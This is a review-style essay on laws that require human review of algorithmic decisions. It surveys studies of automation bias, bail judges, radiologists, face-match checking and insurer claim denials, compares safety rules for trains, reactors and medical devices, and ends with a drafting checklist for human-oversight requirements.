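The argument that the state owes people a human decision does not depend on error rates. Lobel replies that the state also owes them equal treatment and consistency. Like Huq, she adds that human reasoning is often hidden too. She cites experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide, and treats this as an irrational fear that laws requiring human decisions may reinforce. Some of those patients may have misjudged the odds, but others may have understood them and still wanted a doctor who would listen. Better statistics would not change the minds of the second group.

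She deals with job losses separately, through retraining, taxation and social welfare, and argues that they should not affect whether a machine is judged safe. That seems right for a law that keeps a driver in a truck only to preserve the job.

Her proposal is harder to accept alongside her view that people should have no general right to know when AI has made a decision. If a legislature adopted both for the same benefit, a claimant wrongly refused by software might not know that software had made the decision, and no official would have the power to reverse it. A right to demand a machine would avoid this problem, because claimants who wanted a person to decide could choose not to use it.

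## How well legally required humans catch errors

Lobel's proposal to forbid human corrections and the laws that require a human reviewer both depend on how many of the software's mistakes reviewers fix and how many correct results they spoil. Lawmakers have seldom looked for evidence of either. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collected 41 documents from around the world on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. The documents rarely cited evidence that oversight works, and those that discussed evidence mostly expressed doubts.

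### Green's survey of 41 policies

Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise an official's discretion to depart from the software. These include Canada's directive and ten documents about risk scores in American criminal courts and in child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green infers from them that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information.

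Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these laws require. An organisation can escape a rule about "solely" automated decisions by adding a nominal human, and in most controversial government systems an official already made the final decision. Letting officials override the software helps only if they can tell when it is wrong, and people judged this badly in most experiments available by 2022. Explanations of the algorithm sometimes made reviewers trust its wrong answers more. Automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

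Catching errors is difficult partly because an agency usually adopts software that it expects to predict better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to find the software's mistakes. Green thinks finding the mistakes is harder than making the predictions.

Green also objects that oversight policies do harm by giving false assurance. An agency can praise its software as more accurate than people and, when critics point to errors, reply that a person checks everything. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false face recognition match. The companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green finds a similar evasion in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court accepted the risk score partly because it had not changed the sentence, even though a score that never changes sentences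 cannot improve them. Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm and its planned oversight before using it.

The claim about false assurance is persuasive whatever the error rates are, because the Detroit companies could blame the investigators without anyone measuring how well investigators check matches. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is broader than its evidence, much of which came from experiments with laypeople. Green also mentions an exception in Allegheny County, where child welfare staff overrode many of the erroneous scores.

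### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

Researchers usually ask whether a person does better with AI than without it, or whether the two together do better than either alone. A law that requires a human reviewer for software that would otherwise run alone raises a slightly different question, whether the reviewer and software together do better than the software alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual results. A value of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems,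 a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, the arrangement most oversight laws assume.

The results behind the average differ sharply between tasks, as one of the experiments shows. It used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for three tasks. The table shows two of them and omits the third, classifying satellite images.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
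|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In experiments reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues, adding a person to the AI lowered accuracy by four percentage points in detecting fake hotel reviews but raised it by seventeen in classifying bird images. Across the experiments, the pair did better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was stronger (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

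This result suggests that as software improves, a required reviewer who has the last word is more likely to make its decisions worse. Wilson and colleagues go too far in taking it to mean that better models may lead to worse outcomes, because people gained more from AI, compared with working alone, when the AI was stronger than they were.

Most of those experiments used older predictive software. In October 2026 the same team published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covered only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier analysis. The results were similar. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35).

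The update also found that pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, a design used in only three experiments in the 2024 analysis. Pairs also gained more over unaided people when the AI explained its advice, which the 2024 analysis had not found. Green's point about explanations may still hold, because an explanation can raise scores by persuading people to follow good advice without helping them notice bad advice. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as hypotheses, because studies that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. They also checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, so they may have missed some of the agents' mistakes.

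### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Average accuracy is a poor guide to discrimination, one of the main risks that human oversight under the AI Act is supposed to reduce. The European Commission's research centre ran an experiment on how human oversight affects discrimination, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

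The researchers had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up as many sums as they could in five minutes and play a game in which they decided how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained software to predict the results from each person's characteristics. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose one of these "applicants" from each of twelve pairs, and earned more if the person they hired or lent to did well. Some worked without software, some had a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which program they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

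The professionals followed the generic program as often as the fair one. Without software, they tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair program and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic program also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

These participants often disregarded the program's advice. Even when it clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Their departures partly reflected the preferences they had stated at the start. Although they rejected much of the good advice, their decisions were still influenced by bias in the bad advice.

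Disagreement with software can reflect bias rather than careful review. Green notes that some official guidance treats disagreement as a sign of real review, warning that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the software too often. By that measure, a manager who regularly overrules a fair ranking in favour of people like themselves would look like a conscientious reviewer.

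In follow-up interviews, thirteen of the professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that individual oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and that the results should inform standards and guidelines under the AI Act. Adding up sums is a crude stand-in for a job, though, and participants saw only six facts about each applicant, while a real recruiter can learn more, for example by phoning a referee.

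### Radiologists

Medicine offers better evidence about experts. In a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from about 87% without AI assistance to about 96% with it, so their errors fell from roughly thirteen per hundred scans to four. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with the AI, or fewer than two per hundred scans, and it affected clinicians at every level of experience. Bauer presents this much-quoted percentage as the AI Act's provision on automation bias failing in practice, but the clinicians still made far fewer errors with the AI than without it. Wang and colleagues proposed hiding the AI's answer in the cases where it was most likely to mislead, which they estimated would cut the bias by about two-fifths.

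In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from past cases. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history or both. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the combined opinion of five senior specialists. But seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance, while seeing the clinical history did.

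The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions. They did better when those predictions were very confident and worse when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated each prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had examined, and so counted some of the same information twice.

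Given those mistakes, the researchers calculate that it is best to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. A rule that every AI reading must go to a doctor, along with the AI's answer, would impose the arrangement they found was rarely best. The algorithm dates from 2019 and used only the image, so the best division of cases has probably changed. The mistakes people make in combining evidence may be more durable.

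A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women divided the work differently. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. In the trial, AI scored each scan for risk, and most scans went to one radiologist while only those with the highest scores went to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, without increasing false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, although that difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results had shown a 44% cut in the number of readings.

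A person still read every scan, so the better arrangement would satisfy a law that required a human in the loop, but not one that required two readers for every scan. The gain came with a change in which scans got a second reader, though the trial cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of the marks on the images.

### Judges who override risk scores

Bail decisions are closer to the cases that worry lawmakers, because the reviewers are officials with power over people. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommended release or detention. The judges could disagree for any reason. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion,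 and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

A strict judge will see little misconduct by defendants simply because most of them are in jail, so the researchers compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They could not observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom lenient judges released.

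On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to override.

The better judges were no more experienced than the weaker ones and overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors, including race. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges also released fewer of the unrelated defendants who followed, with their release rate falling by up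 to about 12 percentage points.

This study is stronger evidence than a laboratory task because the judges were doing their ordinary work. State law also told them to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they could not justify a bad override by pointing to some other goal. The results suggest that a single rule for all judges will be wrong for some of them. Forbidding overrides would have improved the average decision, but it would also have blocked the overrides of the only judges who were improving on the software.

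In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, giving judges a pretrial risk assessment did not make their bail decisions more accurate, and the software alone generally did worse than the judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts and AI, reports similarly mixed results. It cites a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk assessment was associated with modest falls in imprisonment and reoffending. It also cites work on sentencing in which a defendant's race, age, job and marital status all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice.

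The way software presents its result can also affect people's decisions. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes bail research in which adding a recommendation changed judges' decisions even though the underlying prediction stayed the same. A law that regulates only a score's accuracy would not address this effect.

### Checking face matches

The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, with the exceptions for police and border authorities described earlier. Early evidence suggested that people do such checks poorly. Green cites research on live face recognition in London, where police officers judged about three times as many matches to be correct as actually were.

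Newer results are better. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) reports that untrained reviewers caught about 80% of the false matches that an algorithm still made at its strictest setting. A stricter setting produces fewer false matches, but those that remain are harder for people to spot, presumably because the faces look alike. Human review therefore contributes less as the software improves, even if the reviewers are just as careful.

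The reviewers' sensitivity was about 1 on a standard scale where 0 means guessing. On the usual statistical model, someone at that level who rejects 80% of false matches will also reject about 44% of correct ones. If two such people had to confirm every match and judged independently, they would let through only 4% of false matches but also fewer than a third of correct ones. In practice, a pair of faces that fools one reviewer will often fool the other, so the second check would stop fewer false matches than this calculation suggests. Trained reviewers, whom the Act requires, should stop more false matches and reject fewer correct ones. An authority that measured only how many false matches its reviewers stopped could overlook how many correct ones they rejected.

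### Insurance denials at a second each

In all of these studies, the reviewer at least looked at the case. The worst reported failures of required review come from American health insurers and concern whether the reviewer looked at all. ProPublica reported in 2023 that a Cigna system let the company's doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

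Patients who sued Cigna in 2023 say that California law already required insurers to review claims in a "thorough, fair, and objective" way. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports their allegation that a single medical director rejected 60,000 claims in one month. Cigna says that its system verifies the coding of standard, low-cost procedures and speeds up payment to doctors, according to Medscape's *Cigna Accused of Using AI, Not Doctors, to Deny Claims*. If so, many of the rejections may have needed little medical judgement, and one second could be enough to confirm that a code is not on a list, though not to find out whether a patient had an unusual reason for the test.

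No court has decided whether a review this brief satisfies the law. On 30 October 2026, the patients suing Cigna asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

Management can also undermine a longer review. UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, software that estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, internal documents from the subsidiary that built the software set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of its forecast, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. Case managers under such a target have a strong reason to follow the forecast, even though they formally have the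 authority to depart from it.

Appeals give a rough idea of how many mistakes such reviews let through. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage plans refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals, or at least 300,000 cases. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all refusals was presumably lower than 80%. Software was not involved in every refusal, either. The figures still suggest that appeals catch many errors the first review missed, and that most patients never appeal.

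Insurers now stress that AI never denies care. UnitedHealth's chief financial officer said in July 2026 that AI does not determine whether the company approves or refuses a request. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter, who works for a hospital billing company, calls such statements technically true. The software approves the straightforward requests and sends the rest to a clinician, who may well start to expect a reason for refusal after seeing only requests the software did not approve. Statutes such as California's SB 1120 govern the clinician's decision but not this sorting.

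### Where checking worked

The successful arrangements had a few features in common, which did not include a warning about bias. In one, software helped people check default judgments, which courts grant when someone who is sued, often over a debt, does not respond. A reviewer has to confirm from the creditor's documents that the case meets a list of requirements, such as a correct address and a debt recent enough to sue on. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people with an AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They made 62% fewer mistakes about the balance owed, and there was no evidence that they missed more problems.

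The assistant gave citations, so a reviewer could check the cited passage for the right date or amount. A bail judge cannot check a risk score this way, because nothing in the file shows whether the defendant will come back to court. The experiment measured how much the assistant helped human reviewers, but it did not test whether they could catch a series of deliberate AI errors. It is therefore better evidence for using software to assist a legally required review than for using a person to catch software's errors.

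The best bail judges and the radiologists with clinical histories had relevant information that the software lacked. Access to such information is a better reason to require a person than the hope that a second look at the same data will find something new. It also supports Colorado's requirement of "primary evidence". But having the information was not enough, because the weaker judges read the same reports and used them badly.

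Green is sceptical of oversight in general, but cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to record a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. An employer could easily adopt that step. It would not have helped in the Cigna case, where the doctors had no time to form a view.

### What the studies leave out

Nearly all of this research measures the corrective role, one of the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues list. Experimenters can count errors only where people agree on the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 also covers fundamental rights, where the right answer is often disputed. For example, a vendor might design a hiring tool to shortlist equal numbers of men and women, while the employer's overseer thinks fairness means ignoring gender. It is unclear whether the vendor's view binds the overseer.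 Until that is settled, no one can say whether the overseer made a mistake by following the tool, or whether automation bias caused it.

Someone may also want a hearing for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which defendants attended by video and which usually lasted less than five minutes. Replacing those judges with the algorithm would have reduced misconduct, and defendants would have lost very little of a hearing. A longer hearing might be worth having even if it didn't reduce errors, but none of these experiments could detect that value.

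There is a little evidence on accountability. Some American judges must win elections to stay in office, so voters can remove them for a bad release. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*) found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive election, and returned to normal soon after. Misconduct rates hardly changed. Public scrutiny made the judges more cautious but no more accurate, which harmed the defendants they detained.

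Deterrence is even harder to study, because an experiment starts after somebody has decided to use the software. A review requirement can prevent errors by making a bad system too slow or expensive to run. For example, obtaining payslips would have slowed Australia's Robodebt demands even if staff were poor at spotting mistakes. A comparison of reviewers with algorithms would not measure that benefit.

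Most research on human oversight is either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which finds it disconnected from what overseers do at work. Wilson and colleagues call for surveys of how often people in real organisations override AI, and for researchers to observe them doing it.

The scarcest evidence is a comparison of the same kind of decision before and after a law began to require a person. The audit of Michigan's fraud accusations came close by comparing cases with and without a human reviewer, but the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. The employment laws that take effect in California and Colorado in 2027 could allow a better comparison. Researchers could compare how often employers reverse the software's recommendations, and how often dismissed workers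 win their cases, before and after each law starts and in neighbouring states without one. They would need employers' records of what the software recommended before the law applied, and many employers have had no reason to keep them.

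## Regulating the whole arrangement of people and machine

Legislators fall into what Crootof and colleagues call the "MABA-MABA trap" when they add a human reviewer and assume that the person and the software will make up for each other's weaknesses. Engineers have divided work this way since at least 1951, when a report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each do better.

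The lists go wrong because people and machines behave differently once they work together. A recruiter who has seen a score reads the CV differently. A pilot who rarely flies by hand loses the skill needed when the autopilot fails, a loss researchers call skill fade. A person who must approve every step slows the software to human speed. The combination can therefore perform worse than either part alone, and a test of only the software would not reveal this.

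People and machines together can also perform better than their separate abilities suggest. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, describes a 2005 online chess tournament in which two American amateurs with computers beat teams of grandmasters and a supercomputer. The amateurs were weaker players but worked better with their machines. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, so a good arrangement can become outdated. Jones argues that laws that simply insert or remove a person tend to backfire because they don't account for how much the person and the machine depend on each other.

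### Accidents that looked like human error

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania cut back the emergency cooling water, which uncovered the reactor core, and part of it melted. They were relying on an instrument that showed a valve as closed when it was open and water was escaping through it. No instrument showed whether water still covered the core, and nobody had trained them for this combination of faults. Replacing the operators would not have fixed the control room's instruments.

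Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing at first blamed the pilots, but investigators then found a design flaw in MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing was relying on pilots to handle an MCAS failure, yet it had rejected a warning light that would have told them when MCAS failed to activate. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company accepted that two employees had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS, which kept important information out of the pilots' training materials.

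Distrusting a machine can be as dangerous as deferring to it. The navigation system of the destroyer USS John S. McCain had often malfunctioned, so the captain ran it in a backup manual mode. He didn't know that this mode removed safeguards and let sailors at different stations transfer steering control without noticing. In 2017 the ship collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. In 1983, though, distrust may have prevented a nuclear war, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. A law that requires reviewers to be sceptical therefore helps little unless they have some way to tell when the machine is wrong.

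The fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in April 2019 shows how much damage a badly planned human check can do, although the alarm used no AI. According to Chiodo and colleagues, French alarms don't call the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts, so a person had to confirm the fire first. An employee on his third day in the job received an alarm message that didn't specify exactly where the fire was. He phoned a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then rang his manager, who didn't answer. Nobody called the brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first alarm. Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into those of the software, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside circumstances such as a bad law, and at Notre-Dame all of these except the software failed.

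### Rules for trains, reactors and medical devices

Some American safety law already covers the operator, the controls and the employer together. Crootof and colleagues describe three examples, as the rules stood in 2022.

The railway rules are the most detailed. Designers of positive train control, the automatic braking system, must allow for operators' limited attention and imperfect memory. They must put displays close to the controls that affect them, put urgent information in the centre of the operator's view and use no more than seven colours. The system must warn operators before they have to act, and explain what it has just done and why. The rule also calls for keeping operators "in the loop" for at least 30 minutes at a time, because someone with nothing to do loses track of the train. A summer 2026 copy of the federal code, CustomsMobile's *Appendix E to Part 236*, still includes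 the principle that the design should suit operators' education and their mental and physical capabilities.

Railway companies must also keep hazard logs and record their assumptions about how people will perform, so that they can later check those assumptions against experience. A similar rule would be useful well beyond railways. For example, the vendor of a CV-ranking tool might have to state that a recruiter needs four minutes per CV, and the employer's logs would show whether recruiters got that long.

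After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required certain applicants for a construction permit to submit a control room design that reflects "state-of-the-art human factor principles". The rule, as the NRC quotes it, requires them to do so before committing to build it. The regulation leaves the details to guidance, and the guidelines on interfaces alone run to 563 pages. The NRC's *Human Factors* lists alarms, lighting, procedures, communication and training among the things that affect operators' performance. *NUREG-0711, Rev. 2*, an earlier edition of the NRC's review manual, also covers testing the finished design and monitoring operators' performance afterwards.

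The FDA's rules are more general. Makers of some moderate-risk devices, such as CPR aids, must test whether the intended users can operate the device effectively. In its guidance, the agency tells designers to consider dark or noisy rooms, moving vehicles, and places where staff might mistake one model for a similar one.

| | Trains | Reactors | Some medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Specific rules on displays, controls and warnings | State-of-the-art design, with detailed guidance | A design that intended users can operate, shown by testing |
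| Training | Operator training, including on fatigue | Operator training and emergency procedures | One way for the maker to reduce risk |
| Staffing and workload | Low information load, and plans to manage fatigue | Part of the licensing review | Largely left to the hospital or other user |

These rules are expensive, and they govern machines that can kill people. Crootof and colleagues accept that lesser harms may not justify the same cost. Success is also easier to define on a railway, where a regulator can count collisions, than in hiring, where people disagree about what is fair. The NRC can also refuse a licence, while most providers of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act assess themselves. Crootof and colleagues criticised the Act's 2021 draft for dividing responsibility between the company that builds a system and the one that uses it, leaving nobody responsible for the combination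 of people and machine. The final Act gives the user more duties but keeps the division.

### Police facial recognition

Crootof and colleagues apply these lessons to a regulator who fears that police will arrest the wrong person because of a false face match. They assume that the regulator wants a human reviewer, and don't argue that one is the right answer.

The regulator should first decide what the reviewer is for. The most likely purpose is to correct errors, since false facial recognition matches affect women and people of colour more often. But a regulator might instead want the reviewer to slow the police down so that they run fewer searches. A reviewer who corrects errors needs training and clear images. If the aim is fewer searches, a cap or a warrant requirement would probably work more reliably than any reviewer.

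The regulator should then look at the surrounding law and politics. Using the technology to track someone's movements may already require a warrant, and it is unclear whether a human check would change that. Police have long subjected Black communities to heavy surveillance. A reviewer who corrects matches does not change whom the police choose to watch, and Crootof and colleagues warn that adding a reviewer could amount to "ethics washing".

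If the regulator still wants a reviewer, police should buy only systems that meet a minimum standard of accuracy and have been tested with human reviewers. The rules should cover the reviewers' training, whether they work for the police, and their job security if they report problems, and should require audits before and during use. A minimum standard would presumably have excluded the Detroit system behind the false arrest mentioned in the previous section. The face-matching experiments suggest that the test should also use the same accuracy setting as officers will, and count the correct matches that reviewers reject.

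### Public approval before use

Green would ban police facial recognition, no matter how good the human reviewers are. For other high-stakes government software, Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify a tool in writing and get public approval before using it.

The agency would first have to show that the software should be used in the decision. That depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is, judged by its accuracy, fairness and openness to inspection. Where a decision needs little discretion and the software is trustworthy, the software can do most of the work, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, they should also decide alone unless research shows that the software helps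 them.

The agency would then test how people use the software, first in quick experiments with laypeople and then with the officials who would use it. After adoption, it would keep monitoring how the software is used, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. For the approval stage, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have since 2018 needed the council's consent to use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could use the public comment procedure that already applies to new regulations.

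This would make it harder for an agency's leaders to blame a junior official for a tool the leaders chose. The main objection is that a small county can't afford two rounds of experiments for every product, and while it waits, its staff keep making decisions that may be worse than the software's. Limiting the process to high-stakes decisions, as Green does, reduces the burden. Counties could share their results, but Green notes that people's responses to an algorithm depend on local details, so a test in one county may not predict what happens in another. The proposal covers only public bodies, so it would not help the warehouse worker.

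### Specifying the involvement and testing it

Other researchers want the law to specify what the person must be able to do. Chiodo and colleagues borrow the idea of an oracle machine from computer science, meaning a program that can pause and send a question to an outside source, here a person. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different results, and the power to stop the program doesn't count. If there are no real questions, the person's role is "trivial monitoring". If there is exactly one, and the answer is the result, the role is "endpoint action". If there is no fixed limit on the number of real questions, it is "involved interaction".

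Chiodo and colleagues use a route planner as an example. A driver who can only take or ignore the suggested route is a trivial monitor. One who picks from a list of fast and fuel-efficient routes is taking an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the planner asks when the driver needs to arrive and what they are carrying, and may recommend the train. Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require at least endpoint action for important decisions, and ideally involved interaction.

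Under this scheme, a warehouse supervisor who can only approve or block a dismissal is a trivial monitor and therefore on the loop. For Baum and Laux, the same supervisor is a gate and therefore in the loop, because no dismissal letter goes out without the supervisor's approval. A statute that required only "a human in the loop" would leave a court to choose between the two definitions. It is safer for a statute to list the reviewer's powers, such as replacing a dismissal with a warning or demanding more evidence.

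Baum and Laux add that a reviewer's place in the causal chain doesn't show whether their judgement is independent. They describe a clinician who has used an early-warning system for so long that the clinician has learned to recognise danger by the system's standards, even when overriding it. A law that relies on a second opinion should therefore favour reviewers who still regularly do the task without the software.

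*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI in software development, suggests a measurement for each condition of real review. For example, an organisation can plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches, or compare the time spent on each case with the time a competent reviewer needs. It can also compare the number of overrides with the software's known error rate. If the software is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who never overrides it has let through about 50 errors. But 50 overrides would not prove that the reviewer caught those errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes a similar point and recommends reading individual cases alongside the statistics.

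There also need to be many planted errors. A reviewer who catches 18 out of 20 has a 90% success rate, but the usual statistical method puts the true rate anywhere between about 68% and 99%. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about AI agents in companies, uses test results to approve a particular combination of software and human review, instead of the software alone.

This approach is vulnerable to capture because the company that wants to use the software would normally choose the test cases and the pass mark, and Baum and Laux acknowledge that there is no objective measure of "safe enough". A regulator could plant the errors itself, without telling the reviewers when. But the Boeing case shows that even a regulator with the power to refuse approval may depend on what the company tells it.

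### Appeals and audits

A legislature can also pursue many of the same goals without requiring a person to review each decision. Crootof and colleagues mention that performance standards and audits can reduce errors, published reasons can justify decisions, and a right to contest decisions can protect people's dignity. Crick argues that notice, reasons and redress belong to the same system as the operator's controls. Appeals direct human effort to disputed cases, in which the affected person often has information the software lacks.

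But appeals come after the harm. Michigan's agency garnished wages before anyone had reviewed its accusations, and a dismissed worker may miss a rent payment before the appeal begins. Many people never appeal, which *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* attributes partly to fear and to ignorance of the procedure, so a small number of complaints doesn't show that a system works well. Audits can find a fault that affects thousands of people, but usually only after it has affected them.

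A law can reduce the problem by delaying the decision's effect until the appeal ends. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off someone's welfare payments. The delay costs money, because some people who lose will already have spent payments they weren't entitled to. It also protects only people who appeal, so there is reason to combine appeals with a tested reviewer where a mistake would be hard to undo.

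### A checklist for the drafter

The table lists what a drafter should decide before writing a requirement for human review. The last column applies these decisions to a law on dismissals that software recommends.

| Item | What the rule should settle | Example for dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| Role | What the person is there to achieve | Catching wrongful dismissals, including those caused by faulty data |
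| Trigger | Which cases need a person, in terms that an outsider can verify | Every dismissal where a manager saw a score beforehand |
| Authority | What the person may do without being penalised | Refuse, give a warning instead, or demand more evidence |
| Information | What the person sees, and in what order | The personnel file and scanner repair records first, then the score |
| Time | The largest caseload allowed | A limit based on how long trained reviewers take in tests |
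| Proof | Records and tests that show the review was real | A written first opinion, planted errors, and a sample of files read by an outsider |
| Liability | Who answers for a failure | The employer and the vendor, with the reviewer liable only for serious carelessness |

The trigger in the example resembles Colorado's presumption. A drafter also has to consider which cases the software sends to a person. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not only on the reviewers' competence. If the software refers only the cases it is unsure about, nobody will see the mistakes it makes with high confidence, so the rule should also require review of a random sample of the rest.

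Formal authority to override an algorithm is of little use to people who put themselves at risk by using it. Crootof and colleagues give the example of NarxCare, software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Many American states require doctors to consult a prescription-monitoring system of this kind, and NarxCare's maker insists that its score does not replace a doctor's judgement. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution, even though researchers worry that the software wrongly flags cancer patients who see several doctors. A rule that lets doctors override the score would need to protect those who record a good reason for doing so.

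Existing laws most often neglect proof that human review is real. Bauer expects that contracts alone will determine this until the AI Act's main duties start in late 2027. A company buying decision software could already require the vendor to support tests with planted errors and to log how long each review takes.

The more closely a reviewer and the software work together, the harder it is to trace a mistake to either of them and assign liability. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable and suggest looking at British asbestos cases, in which workers could not prove which employer's fibres had caused their cancer. In 2006 the House of Lords held each employer liable in proportion to its contribution to the risk. Within three months, Parliament changed the rule for that cancer to let a victim claim the full amount from any one responsible employer, which must then recover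 the others' shares from them. Parliament's version would suit a dismissed worker better, because the worker rarely knows whether the employer or the vendor made the mistake, and one of them may be unable to pay.
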